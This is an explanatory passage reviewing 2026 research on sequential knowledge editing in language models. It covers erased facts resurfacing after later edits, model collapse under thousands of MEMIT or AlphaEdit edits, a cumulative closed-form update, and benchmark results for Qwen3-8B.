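The result of a check made after one edit may not hold after the next. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes small models from which the experimenters had erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower. In Qwen2-0.5B, the loss on that fact fell from 8.91 to 4.85 after they erased two unrelated concepts. This corresponds to a rise in probability from about 0.01% to 0.8%, compared with 95% before any edit. Because unrelated edits can partly restore an erased fact, the editor needs to repeat the checks after every later edit.

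A longer series of edits can make the whole model break down. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B sequentially. With both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, edit success and general language ability had fallen sharply after 2,000 edits. Making all 10,000 edits at once did much less damage. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) links such breakdowns to gradual distortion of the weight matrices' main directions, on which general abilities depend.

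Liu and colleagues therefore calculate each new set of weights as if all the edits so far had been made together:

W = W₀ + BA⁻¹, with A = λ₁ Σ kkᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ and B = λ₁ Σ (v − W₀k)kᵀ

W₀ is the original matrix, k and v are the key and value of each edit, and K₀ holds keys from ordinary text. The two λs balance new facts against old ones. A new edit adds one term to each sum, so the editor doesn't have to store every earlier edit. In the worst case, the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits if the method ignores earlier edits, and with the logarithm of that number if the method only protects their keys. With this formula, the size stays below a fixed limit.

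The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Edits and dataset | New fact | Reworded prompts | Other facts kept | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, CounterFact | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 10,000, CounterFact | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |
| 1,000, ZsRE | 94.8% | 89.1% | 38.2% | 73.5% |
| 10,000, ZsRE | 90.9% | 84.5% | 37.2% | 70.5% |

The model remained usable, but its scores for other facts were already very low after the first 1,000 edits. It is hard to say how much of that was damage from the edits without the unedited model's score on the same measure. The stable MMLU scores don't rule out such damage.

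Other methods also keep working through more edits than MEMIT. *HiEdit* (2026), which chooses different layers for different facts, gives examples of correct answers from Llama-3-8B after 20,000 edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that early edits can help later ones succeed if the editor normalizes each update using running statistics.

These tests measure whether models can state new facts, not whether they can reason with them. The main experiments with CaKE, MCircKE, LEGIBLE and REdit applied their edits separately, so they don't show whether the path to London would still work after thousands of later edits.

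The closest test comes from *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), which trains models to reason with new facts introduced through stories. The researchers trained on the MQuAKE edits in five successive batches. Performance on earlier batches declined gradually and modestly, and they found no loss on MMLU, their general test. The method trains on reasoning examples without tracing a circuit, so the result provides little evidence about edits that repeatedly change the same traced heads.
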